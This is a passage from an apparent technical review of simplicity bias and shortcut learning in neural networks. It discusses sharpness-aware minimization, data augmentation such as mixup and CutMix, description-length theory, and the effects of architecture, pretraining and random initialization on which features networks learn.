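Several studies associate SAM with simpler networks. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) measured a layer's feature rank, the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in its activations. In one image transformer, SAM reduced the rank from 412 to 346 halfway through the network and from 680 to 617 at the end. The rank fell in nearly every network and layer they compared, although in one case it rose from 301 to 477. In a small network, the rank fell because SAM switched off many of the hidden units.

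A layer's rank can fall without the network losing a predictive feature. If a layer has 100 equally strong directions, one for the digit, one for the photograph and 98 for details irrelevant to the label, removing half of the irrelevant directions would cut the rank to about 51 and leave both features intact. A probe might even detect the photograph more easily with less noise. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that features from the middle of SAM-trained networks transferred well to other image collections. Their results are therefore compatible with the lower probe errors Springer and colleagues found.

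The theory in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) is harder to reconcile with those probe errors. It concerns the flattest of the two-layer networks that fit the training data perfectly. Under the theory's conditions, all hidden units in such a network receive the same input as one another on each training example, so the whole network acts like a single unit. The main theorem covers activation functions that always increase, and with these, one straight cut separates the classes in the training data. This is nearly what Shah and colleagues mean by simplicity, and it rules out relying on a slab feature, which needs several cuts.

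The result applies only when there are at least as many input coordinates as training examples. A single cut can then fit any set of labels, so no harder feature is needed. The result doesn't cover the synthetic data from 2020, which had 50 coordinates and tens of thousands of examples. When Gatmiry and colleagues ran simulations with more examples than coordinates, the hidden units settled into a small number of groups instead of one. Their convergence proof is for SGD with random noise added to the labels, not SAM. It carries over to SAM only through earlier work, which showed that SAM with one example per batch also favors flat solutions in the sense used here.

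Chang and Khanna study which solutions a training method stays near after reaching them. Near a minimum, SAM behaves like SGD on a more sharply curved loss, so it leaves some solutions where SGD would stay. Their theory predicts that solutions are most stable when many training examples depend on the same hidden units, and least stable when the network memorizes each example with a separate unit.

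Chang and Khanna illustrate this with strings of bits, each +1 or −1, where the label is the product of the first two. The simplest network has four hidden units, one for each combination of those two bits. A more complex one also distinguishes the third bit and needs eight units, each covering half as many examples. Both networks fit the data and are equally flat by construction. SGD favors the network with fewer units, and SAM favors it more strongly.

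However, the third bit in this example carries no information about the label, so ignoring it is correct. Extreme simplicity bias is different because the ignored feature predicts the label as well as the simple one does. If the third bit had always equaled the label, it would not have divided the examples into smaller groups, and the theory would give no reason to ignore it. A slab feature might divide them, because examples in different bands can activate different units. SAM could then strengthen the bias, but the paper doesn't analyze that case.

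Chang and Khanna's experiment provides only modest support. As the radius increased to 0.1, the number of directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in the hidden layer fell from 6.2 to 5.6. The measure of how much examples share the same curvature, which the theory links to stability, fell by half. They cite Springer and colleagues as agreeing that SAM leads to simpler or more generalizable representations, although Springer and colleagues argue that SAM counteracts simplicity bias.

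Both accounts can hold if SAM discourages memorization and also makes a second predictive feature easier to decode. They could still differ on whether the network relies on that feature. If the digit is always right, a network that uses only the digit already applies one rule to all its examples, so the stability theory gives no reason for SAM to move away from that solution, but the mechanisms that Springer and colleagues propose would keep adding signal from the photographs. None of these papers appears to test a SAM-trained network on images with the digits and photographs shuffled, which would show whether that signal affects its predictions.

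## Data augmentation and the amount of training data

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of images, which may be cropped, recolored or blended with other images. If the simple feature predicts the wrong label in some copies, augmentation has added conflicting examples to data that had none. A network can still fit every copy using the simple feature alone if the alterations leave that feature intact. Collecting more images has a similar limit, because a network that uses only the simple feature makes no errors on the new images unless that feature predicts the wrong label for some of them.

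### Changing the simple feature

Suppose a set of colored digits has two classes, and both color and digit shape always match the label. At every step, an augmentation picks some of the images and gives each one either class's color at random. Recoloring half the images makes the color wrong in a quarter of them. The formulas for conflicting examples then apply, with p = 0.25:

| Share of images recolored | Color matches the label | Lowest loss from color alone | Digit's gradient once color is learned, relative to the start |
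|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Recoloring changes the problem so that only the digit rule can reach zero loss. Without it, the color rule also reaches zero loss, and the training method determines which of the two the network learns. A network that uses the digit after recoloring therefore hasn't necessarily overcome a preference for simple features. Augmentation is still a good remedy in practice, but engineers have to know which feature is misleading. For the MNIST-CIFAR images, they would have to shuffle the digits during training.

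Removing the color works less reliably than randomizing it. If the augmentation turns half the images grey, color still predicts the digit correctly in the others. The network must learn the digit shapes for the grey images, but it can keep using color for the rest, and it may follow color when color and shape disagree. With random colors it can't do this, because it can't tell which images have been recolored.

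An augmentation can also make the simple feature harder to learn without making it less predictive. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, shifted a misleading feature by up to two pixels at random in each epoch and left all other pixels unchanged. Test performance improved significantly. Small shifts don't change the feature's relation to the label, so the benefit presumably came from slowing the network's learning of that feature relative to harder ones.

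### Texture and shape in photographs

Early work on texture and shape showed that augmentation can damage either feature. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of images that a network classified by shape, out of those it classified by either shape or texture.

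Engineers commonly train networks on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop often cuts off the object's outline but keeps its texture. Training on crops from the center of the image instead raised shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet.

Color distortion, blur and noise disturb texture more than shape. Hermann and colleagues added these to a ResNet-50's training one after another. The table gives their results, with each row keeping the changes above it.

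| Change | Shape bias | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Color distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
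| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last network classified more than three times as many images by shape as the first, so it had not only become worse at recognizing texture. Accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. The loss of ImageNet accuracy may be partly avoidable, because in another comparison, training a ResNet-50 with the augmentation and schedule of SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabeled images, raised its shape bias from 21.9% to 40.4% and slightly increased its accuracy.

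Higher learning rates also increased shape bias. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the randomness of large steps acts somewhat like noise added to the images.

These results show that augmentation can substantially change how much networks rely on a feature, but they aren't clear evidence about simplicity bias. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks directly on images with conflicting shape and texture, the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. The preference for texture therefore seems to come from the ImageNet photographs and how engineers crop them, and texture may not be the simpler feature. An AlexNet that usually classified by texture also still represented shape, which probes identified from its last convolutional layer with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

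### How generic augmentation makes rare features learnable

Many augmentations don't target a particular shortcut, but Shen and colleagues explain how they can still change which features a network learns. In their model, an image consists of patches. One patch contains a useful feature, which indicates the label, and another contains strong random noise. Each image contains only one of several useful features, such as a cow facing right or a cow facing left.

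The network can classify a training image correctly by learning its useful feature or by memorizing its noise. Learning a feature takes time proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of images that contain it. Memorizing an image takes time proportional to n/σ^q, where n is the number of images, σ is the strength of the noise and q is a power set by the activation function. The network therefore learns only the features that appear in more than roughly σ^q/n of the images, and memorizes the images that contain rarer ones.

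Suppose there are 10,000 images, σ^q is 100 and 0.5% of the cows face left. Leaving out constants, memorizing an image takes a time of 100 and learning the left-facing feature takes 200, so the network memorizes the 50 left-facing images. Adding a mirrored copy of every image makes the two directions equally common, so learning either feature now takes a time of 2. Memorizing an image takes 200 because there are twice as many images.

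Shen and colleagues also sketch, without a formal proof, how a misleading feature fits into this model. The more the feature's frequency differs between the classes, the faster the network learns it. If grass appears in 90% of cow pictures and 30% of the others, it drives learning in proportion to the difference, 60 percentage points.

Mirroring helps only because it turns the common feature into the rare one, and no simple operation turns a brown cow into a black one. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) studies an augmentation that doesn't require a way to turn one feature into the other. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, for example 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the paper's model, too, each image contains noise and either a common or a rare feature. Among n training images, the share with the rare feature is about n^(−3/4),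 or roughly 10 of 10,000 images if constants are left out.

They proved that ordinary training memorizes the images with the rare feature and then makes errors on new ones, while mixup brings the test error close to zero. Mixup helps because blending images links the learning of the two features. Each hidden unit in the model squares its response to a patch. For example, a unit might respond with 1 to the common feature and 0.01 to the rare one. On an unblended image, the push toward the rare feature is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, apart from a factor that depends on the loss. If mixup blends two images of the same class so that one patch contains 60% of the common feature and 40% of the rare one, the response is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604. The push is then 2 × 0.604 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is 24 times as strong.

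This benefit arises mostly early in training, and Zou and colleagues found that switching mixup off partway through worked about as well as keeping it on, or better. They also found that on CIFAR-10 photographs, mixup worked about as well when they blended the labels in different proportions from the images. This casts doubt on an older explanation that mixup helps by making networks behave almost linearly between training examples, which would favor simple boundaries.

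*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to two image augmentations. Cutout blanks out a region of an image, while CutMix fills the region with part of another image and blends the labels in proportion to area. The data model again has useful features of different rarity and noise of different strengths. Networks trained with Cutout learn features that are too rare for ordinary training to pick up, and networks trained with CutMix learn even rarer ones. Cutout helps because it sometimes removes the strong noise that the network had used to memorize an image. The network's error on that image then rises again, and learning the useful feature can reduce it.

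In all three models, the harder feature is hard to learn because it is rare, not because it needs a complex decision boundary. Images that contain it also lack the common feature, so a network that ignores it has to memorize them. Every MNIST-CIFAR image pairs a photograph with a digit that always predicts the correct label, so these theorems do not apply.

The augmentations would affect those images differently. Mirroring leaves a zero or a one recognizable, so the digit still predicts every label. Mixup blends the digits in the same proportions as the labels, so a network could estimate the blended label from the digits alone. Cutout sometimes hides the digit, which forces the network to learn something from the photograph, but the network can still use the digit whenever it is visible.

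CutMix could do more because it would create partial conflicts without anyone having to say which feature is simple. If it replaces only the photograph, using one from the other class, the digit indicates one class while the label is an even mixture of both. A network that uses only the digit cannot distinguish this image from an unaltered one, so it can no longer reach the lowest possible loss. However, a network might still avoid learning the photographs by detecting the edges of the pasted region.

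### When augmentation strengthens a shortcut

CutMix had a very different effect on images with two shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a data set in which the network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25% of images.

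They measured reliance on each shortcut as the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between images distributed like the training set and images where that shortcut is wrong and the other is right. A value near zero is best.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Mixup | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| Cutout | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
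| AugMix (mixtures of random distortions) | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix reduced reliance on the object but nearly tripled the drop in accuracy when the background was wrong. With both shortcuts wrong, accuracy was about 10%, compared with 28% after ordinary training. One possible reason is that the background fills much of the image, so the visible area of each background roughly matches its share of the blended label, while a pasted region may cover the car completely. The small changes from Cutout and AugMix are weaker evidence because the results don't include a measure of variation between runs.

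The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, which aims augmentation at both shortcuts. It swaps backgrounds and objects between classes and trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration. Another layer estimates which alteration an image resembles and weights the predictions accordingly. The method works because it disrupts both shortcuts, but it requires knowing what they are.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is mixed. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and networks use it to recognize cartons. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 22 points for one trained with CutMix, which suggests that CutMix reduced reliance on the watermark. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network and kept the rest fixed, the increase was 30 points with ordinary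 training and 32 with CutMix. Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network already has, so this result may not reflect the effect of CutMix during full training.

In the same last-layer tests, augmentation aimed at texture and augmentation aimed at the background each increased the watermark's effect from 30 to 36 points. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the 6-point difference corresponds to only three carton images.

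*MiMu* (2025) studied transformers trained on photographs with background and watermark shortcuts. Performance with both shortcuts was often between the levels with each one alone, so a second shortcut can partly replace the first instead of adding to the damage.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) measured reliance on shortcuts in UrbanCars more directly, by swapping one shortcut and counting changed predictions. Swapping the background changed 22.9% of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50's predictions, and swapping the object changed 18.0%. The paper's own method, which intervenes on shortcuts and here used a hand-made list, reduced these figures to 1.0% and 0.3% and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. The comparison did not include CutMix. With ordinary training, accuracy dropped 8.3 points when only the background was wrong, about half the drop in the 2022 experiment, so the size of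 these effects depends on details of training.

### How more data can change the preferred feature

Adding training images can change which feature a network uses even if the share of exceptions stays the same. In the description-length theory of Marty and colleagues, the change happens once the more accurate rule saves more bits on predictions than its extra length adds.

Suppose a color rule takes 100 bits to describe and a digit rule takes 2,000. The digit is always right and the color is right in 75% of examples, so predicting from color costs an extra 0.81 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the color rule costs 100 + 811 = 911 bits in total and beats the digit rule. With 10,000 examples it costs about 8,200 bits and loses. The switch comes at 1,900/0.81, or about 2,300 examples. The more reliable the color, the later it comes:

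| Color matches the label | Extra bits per example | Examples needed to favor the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 2,300 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 6,600 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 23,500 |
| 99.99% | 0.0015 | 1.3 million |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

To estimate a rule's length for a real network, Marty and colleagues shuffle all the other features, train the network on a small number of examples and measure how well it predicts the next block of examples. They repeat this with more and more data. The length is the network's total loss, in bits, before it has fully learned the feature. For example, if the loss is 1 bit on each of the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits on each of the next 400 and zero afterwards, the rule's length is 300 bits.

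Marty and colleagues tested the predictions on colored digits, labeled by whether the digit is at least 5. For each amount of data, they trained new fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. They measured how much the networks relied on each feature by shuffling one feature at a time in the test images. When color matched the label 75% of the time and the digit always did, networks trained on little data relied mainly on color, while those trained on more data relied mainly on the digit. The switch happened close to the predicted amount of data.

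More data can also make a network stop relying on the feature its designers want it to use. In another experiment, the digit matched the label only 85% of the time, and color alone carried no information about the label. A pattern in one column of pixels showed whether to read the color normally or in reverse, so the pattern and color together always gave the label, but using them required learning 100 patterns. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and on the pattern and color when they had more.

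Across different levels of reliability and numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This strongly supports the theory on this task, although the predictions come from training the same kind of network on each feature separately. Real networks shifted gradually, whereas the idealized learner drops one feature as soon as another gives a shorter description. Marty and colleagues used only small networks and simple images because estimating the description lengths requires training many networks from scratch.

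Neither of the two experiments they describe in detail has a simple feature that is always right. When the simple feature is always right, the theory predicts no switch at any amount of data, and a rule that combines both features is longer with no benefit. Augmented copies don't change this if the simple feature remains right in all of them. New images help only if they come from a source where the simple feature is sometimes wrong. The prediction agrees with the 2020 results, in which networks trained on tens of thousands of examples ignored the harder features completely.

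The 2020 experiment with a noisy linear coordinate is a harder test for the theory. A tenth of its 40,000 training examples were ambiguous, and the linear rule needs about 1 extra bit to encode the label of each, or 4,000 bits in total. The theory therefore predicts that a network will switch to a seven-band coordinate if that rule is less than 4,000 bits longer than the linear one. If a network does no better than guessing until it has seen 4,000 examples, then predicts perfectly, its rule is about 4,000 bits long. The failure to switch in 2020 contradicts the theory if networks need far fewer examples than this to learn seven bands, but is consistent with it if they need many more, and a training set ten times larger might then have produced the switch. Training networks on the seven-band coordinates alone, with different numbers of examples, would show how many they need.

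## Architecture, pretraining and the bias present before training

How many examples a network needs to learn a feature also depends on its architecture and on what its weights already encode when training starts. Shah and colleagues (2020) found that every architecture they trained from random weights ignored the harder features when the simple one was fully predictive. When the neglect is partial, depth and activation function can change its strength. Pretraining can teach a network the harder feature in advance. Even untrained networks often favor simple functions, so gradient descent may not be the only source of the bias.

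### Strong features and reliable features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that most data sets mix together: how often a feature gives the right label, and how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They built each example in three steps:

1. Choose a label y, which is +1 or −1, and draw two numbers from normal distributions with variance 1. Each number has a mean of y·μ, with its own value of μ. A larger μ makes the number's sign match the label more often.
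2. Multiply each number by its own strength and spread it over 100 inputs along a random direction.
3. Add the two results.

Increasing one feature's strength makes it dominate the inputs without making it more informative. A single cut is enough for either feature, so the weaker one is harder to extract only because of its lower strength.

In the experiment on depth, the strong feature was 64 times as strong as the weak one, but it was right 85% of the time, while the weak feature was right 90% of the time. Within each class, the two features had a correlation of 0.6. With these settings, the best possible classifier gives the weak feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the strong one, after correcting for their strengths. This classifier is right 90.7% of the time, which is less than one percentage point better than using the weak feature alone.

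Hermann and colleagues measured a network's bias by testing the network on 900 combinations of the two features, evenly spaced on a grid. Their reliance score is +1 if the predictions follow only the strong feature, −1 if they follow only the weak one, and 0 if they depend equally on both. The bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's score. In one example, the bias was 0.53.

Bias increased with depth in fully connected networks trained on 3,200 examples. Hermann and colleagues show this effect as a color map, so its exact size is hard to judge. Bias was also larger with nonlinear activation functions. A linear network with one hidden layer was nearly unbiased, but the same network became biased when its hidden units used ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for input z, or tanh, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1.

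The linear result seems to conflict with that of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied heavily on a strong shortcut. The difference probably comes from the data and the loss. Hermann and colleagues used squared error on data with no noise coordinates. A linear model that minimizes squared error makes the same predictions however the features are scaled, because its weights can adjust to compensate. Puli and colleagues used the logistic loss, and their model could memorize the shortcut's exceptions from the noise.

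The depth effect may arise because small differences in strength multiply from layer to layer. If every layer passes on one direction at full strength and another at half strength, the first is twice as strong as the second after one layer and 256 times as strong after eight. The output then varies almost entirely along one direction, which researchers call a low-rank bias. The gradient that reaches the first layer along the weaker direction is also smaller, because it passes through the same layers. But this multiplication happens in linear networks too, so it can't explain why nonlinear networks were more biased at the same depth.

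Hermann and colleagues also analyzed very wide networks with one hidden layer. Training such a network is approximately regression with a fixed kernel, which describes how much a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a change in each feature's strength, a. A linear network was equally sensitive to both features, but a ReLU network was more sensitive to the one with the larger a·μ.

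This formula gives the extra strength a feature needs to make up for lower reliability. If the weak feature is right 90% of the time, a feature that is right 85% of the time needs only about 1.2 times its strength to have more influence, and one that is right 60% of the time needs about 5.1 times. However, the analysis provides little information about the size of the bias, because the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative and the proof relies on tightly clustered data and a quadratic approximation of the kernel.

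The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's color helped predict the label. When both colors were equally reliable, the network relied more on the circle's color the larger the circle was. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network favored the circle's color even when it was less reliable than the square's. On Waterbirds images, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning it grey made networks more accurate when the background was misleading.

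*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the idea of availability to realistic data sets by measuring how closely a feature's labels align with the patterns that the network's kernel learns fastest. In a small experiment with four clusters, adding the output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues moved a network's decision boundary toward the one it learned with squared error. Hermann and colleagues found a bias when training with squared error, so the penalty may not remove a bias that comes from feature strength.

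The synthetic experiments of Hermann and colleagues show that depth and nonlinearity can make a network rely too much on a strong feature. But even the more reliable feature in these experiments was wrong on a tenth of the examples, so they don't test whether a shallower network would use a harder feature when the simple one is always right.

### What a pretrained network already knows

A pretrained network may already represent the harder feature before it is trained on the task. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) demonstrates this with a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds. Training only a new last layer, using the retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 60.0% for the ordinarily trained network of Sagawa and colleagues.

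Training the whole network with group DRO, a method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, reached 91% with the same architecture, only 2.8 points higher. Training on Waterbirds could therefore have contributed at most 2.8 points in this comparison. For this reason, the paper advises against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method improves feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

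Training mattered more on the other data sets, where every model had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining if it had first trained on the task. Architecture and pretraining still had a large effect. For both convolutional networks and image transformers, models that did better on ordinary test images also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. On CelebA, training often made gender, the misleading feature, less decodable.

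Retraining the last layer also sharply raised worst-group accuracy in the Adam experiments on MNIST-CIFAR images, but those networks had started from random weights, with no earlier training on photographs. The ImageNet network already contained nearly all the useful information about birds before training on the task began. A high score after retraining therefore means something different in the two cases.

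A calculation shows why pretraining also changes which features a network uses. Suppose a frozen network represents a simple feature with size 1 and a harder feature with size r, and both always match the label. Training adjusts only the last layer, whose weights start at zero, so each weight grows in proportion to its feature's size. A feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its size, so the harder feature contributes r² times as much as the simple one. If r is 0.5, the harder feature supplies a fifth of the total score, and the network does not show extreme simplicity bias.

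In a network with random weights, r may start close to zero. The hidden layers must first learn to extract the harder feature, and the example weights may fade before the layers have learned it. Pretraining removes this delay, which probably explains why the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds images with fully predictive backgrounds could still recognize birds against plain grey.

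Training from random weights tests whether a network learns the harder feature at all, whereas further training of a pretrained network mainly tests which of its existing features it comes to rely on. Most of the results on Waterbirds and CelebA, including the learning-rate test on a Swin Transformer, come from pretrained networks, so they provide little evidence about the original 2020 result.

Pretraining does not remove the preference for strong features. When Hermann and colleagues trained a new last layer on a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the model still relied more on the background when the bird in the image was small or the background was clear. They concluded that pretraining helped, but that how much the model relied on each feature still depended on how available that feature was.

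### Simplicity in untrained networks

Gradient descent trained all the networks described so far, which makes it hard to separate its influence from that of the architecture. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, therefore studied networks with random weights and no training. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of two-dimensional inputs and treated its outputs as a grey image. They then measured the complexity of that image in three ways. One measure splits the image into waves and averages their frequencies:

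complexity = Σ c(k)·k / Σ c(k),

where c(k) is the strength of the waves with frequency k. If waves of frequency 1 have a strength of 0.9 and waves of frequency 20 have a strength of 0.1, the complexity is 2.9. With the strengths reversed, it is 18.1. The other measures use polynomials instead of waves, or how well a compression algorithm can shorten the list of outputs. All three gave similar results.

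| Makes random networks simpler | Has no effect | Makes random networks more complex |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width | Tanh, sine and Gaussian activation functions |
| Small weights | Size of the constant terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying activations by each other |

Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations to a fixed average and spread, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. ReLU networks are an exception to two entries in the table, because almost all ReLU networks with random weights had simple outputs, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine, output complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or the weights larger.

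So not every neural network favors simple functions. Teney and colleagues also built a network from fixed waves that had no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, its outputs looked like noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless because it did not generalize.

The complexity of networks before training was related to what they learned. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several integers and determine which part of a repeating cycle the sum fell in. ReLU networks solved only the version with the longest cycle. On versions with shorter cycles, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions solved all versions when the researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a suitable constant. Shorter cycles required larger constants, which also made the untrained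 networks more complex.

They then tested this constant on images that joined a handwritten digit to a colored band. The network had to predict a number proportional to both the digit's value and the color's intensity, so either feature alone was enough to predict it. To measure reliance, they randomized one feature at a time in the test images. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, small constants led the two-layer networks to rely on color. The networks predicted best from the digit at an intermediate constant and became worse at using it at larger constants.

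This is some of the most direct evidence that architecture can change which feature a network uses even when the simple feature is always right. However, it comes from small networks trained on a regression task, and the paper plots the results without giving exact values. The paper also does not show whether the networks with the smallest constants ignored the digit completely.

The constant may also change the layer's effective learning rate, although Teney and colleagues chose it because it imitates larger weights without side effects on optimization. A constant α makes the gradient for the weights α times as large, then multiplies the effect of each weight change by α again, so a step of plain gradient descent changes the input to the activation function α² times as much. Doubling the constant therefore acts partly like quadrupling that layer's learning rate. Reducing the learning rate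 to compensate would show how much of the change comes from the architecture's preferred complexity.

When Teney and colleagues trained a network with a bias toward simplicity from a complex starting function, gradient descent did not keep the complexity. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, a network that had already learned seven-band coordinates kept using them after a linear coordinate became available. Its starting weights encoded a rule that predicted the label, so there was less reason for training to remove it.

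Transformers share some of these biases. Teney and colleagues prompted an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, with one random token and had it generate 100 more, repeating this with 1,000 sets of random weights. The sequences were relatively simple on average, and replacing the activation function with ReLU made them even simpler. Tanh and sine made them more complex, as did larger scaling factors in layer normalization. These results suggest that transformers inherit a simplicity bias from their components, but do not show which of two predictive features a trained transformer will use.

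### Comparing gradient descent with random guessing

Untrained networks show what an architecture tends to compute. To learn which solutions that fit the training data it tends to produce, researchers can draw random weights many times and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly. This method, called guess and check, uses no gradients, so any preference for some solutions over others among the remaining networks comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

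Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), argue that the choice of optimizer has little effect on how well networks generalize. They found that several methods that use no gradients reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples. In their account, this is because weights that generalize well occupy much more of the weight space than weights that fit the training data but generalize badly, so even random guessing usually finds good ones.

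Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated Chiang and colleagues' comparison of SGD with randomly guessed weights and found a problem with SGD's starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives very large outputs. As soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly, those examples barely affect the updates, so SGD almost stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of them. This made SGD look no better than guessing.

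Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 using 16 training images. They also collected 2,000 random networks that fitted the same images.

| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard scaling for each layer | 96.3% |

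Guess and check gave similar results with the other starting weights, because rescaling a ReLU network's layers does not change its classifications. Guessing the labels would give about 50% accuracy, so the architecture alone adds about 33 points on this task, and well-initialized SGD adds another 13. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, and it improved nearly all of them.

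The tasks had to be tiny because guess and check takes exponentially longer with more data. A random rule fits 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images for digits and 24 for CIFAR-10 photographs. They confirmed their main results with a fully connected network and a small ResNet.

Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD. Widening random networks left their accuracy about the same and did not change the probability that they fitted the data. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which found boundaries farther from the training examples in wider networks. More depth made random networks less accurate and either reduced the accuracy of SGD-trained networks or left it unchanged. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but say that it may not hold with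 more training data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* reaches a different conclusion about depth in a theoretical analysis of matrix factorization, where a network multiplies several weight matrices to reconstruct a target matrix. It proves that guess and check generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases. In these studies, gradient descent can do better than guess and check, but the effect of depth depends on the task. A preference for low-rank solutions can be what matrix factorization needs, whereas digits and photographs may require more than a few directions.

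Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the probabilities of individual solutions instead of average accuracy. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to all test examples. For each function, they estimated how often SGD reached it and how often random weights would produce it, given that the network fitted the training data. The two probabilities correlated closely, and the paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of the bias toward simple functions.

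For this comparison, Mingard and colleagues estimated the random networks' probabilities with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks, because direct sampling would have been too slow. Peleg and Hein object that this approximation does not apply to practical networks. The 2021 study also found smaller differences that depend on hyperparameters, and suggests that its approach could help explain the effects of batch size, learning rate and choice of optimizer. These settings could therefore change which feature a network uses even when the overall match is close.

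Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the simplicity bias by setting the standard deviation of the networks' random weights to values between 1 and 8. The networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units and took seven bits as input. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to label them. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded the function each set produced.

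A random network can favor each simple function individually and still produce mostly complex ones, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. Roughly 2ᴷ functions have a description of K bits. If the network produces each one with probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the falling probability cancels the growing number of functions, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), the network is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely to produce a function with a 100-bit description as one with a 20-bit description.

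When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the tanh networks were close to the balanced case. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average function, but complex functions together had most of the probability. Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks with large starting weights generalized much worse. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while those with small starting weights usually learned simpler ones.

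Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD could not compensate for the weak simplicity bias of networks with large starting weights. But they recorded each function as soon as the network fitted the training data, so SGD had little time to change it further. Large starting weights can also make training stall, as happened in Chiang and colleagues' experiments. Changing the standard deviation of the starting weights therefore altered both the architecture's simplicity bias and the conditions under which SGD trained the network.

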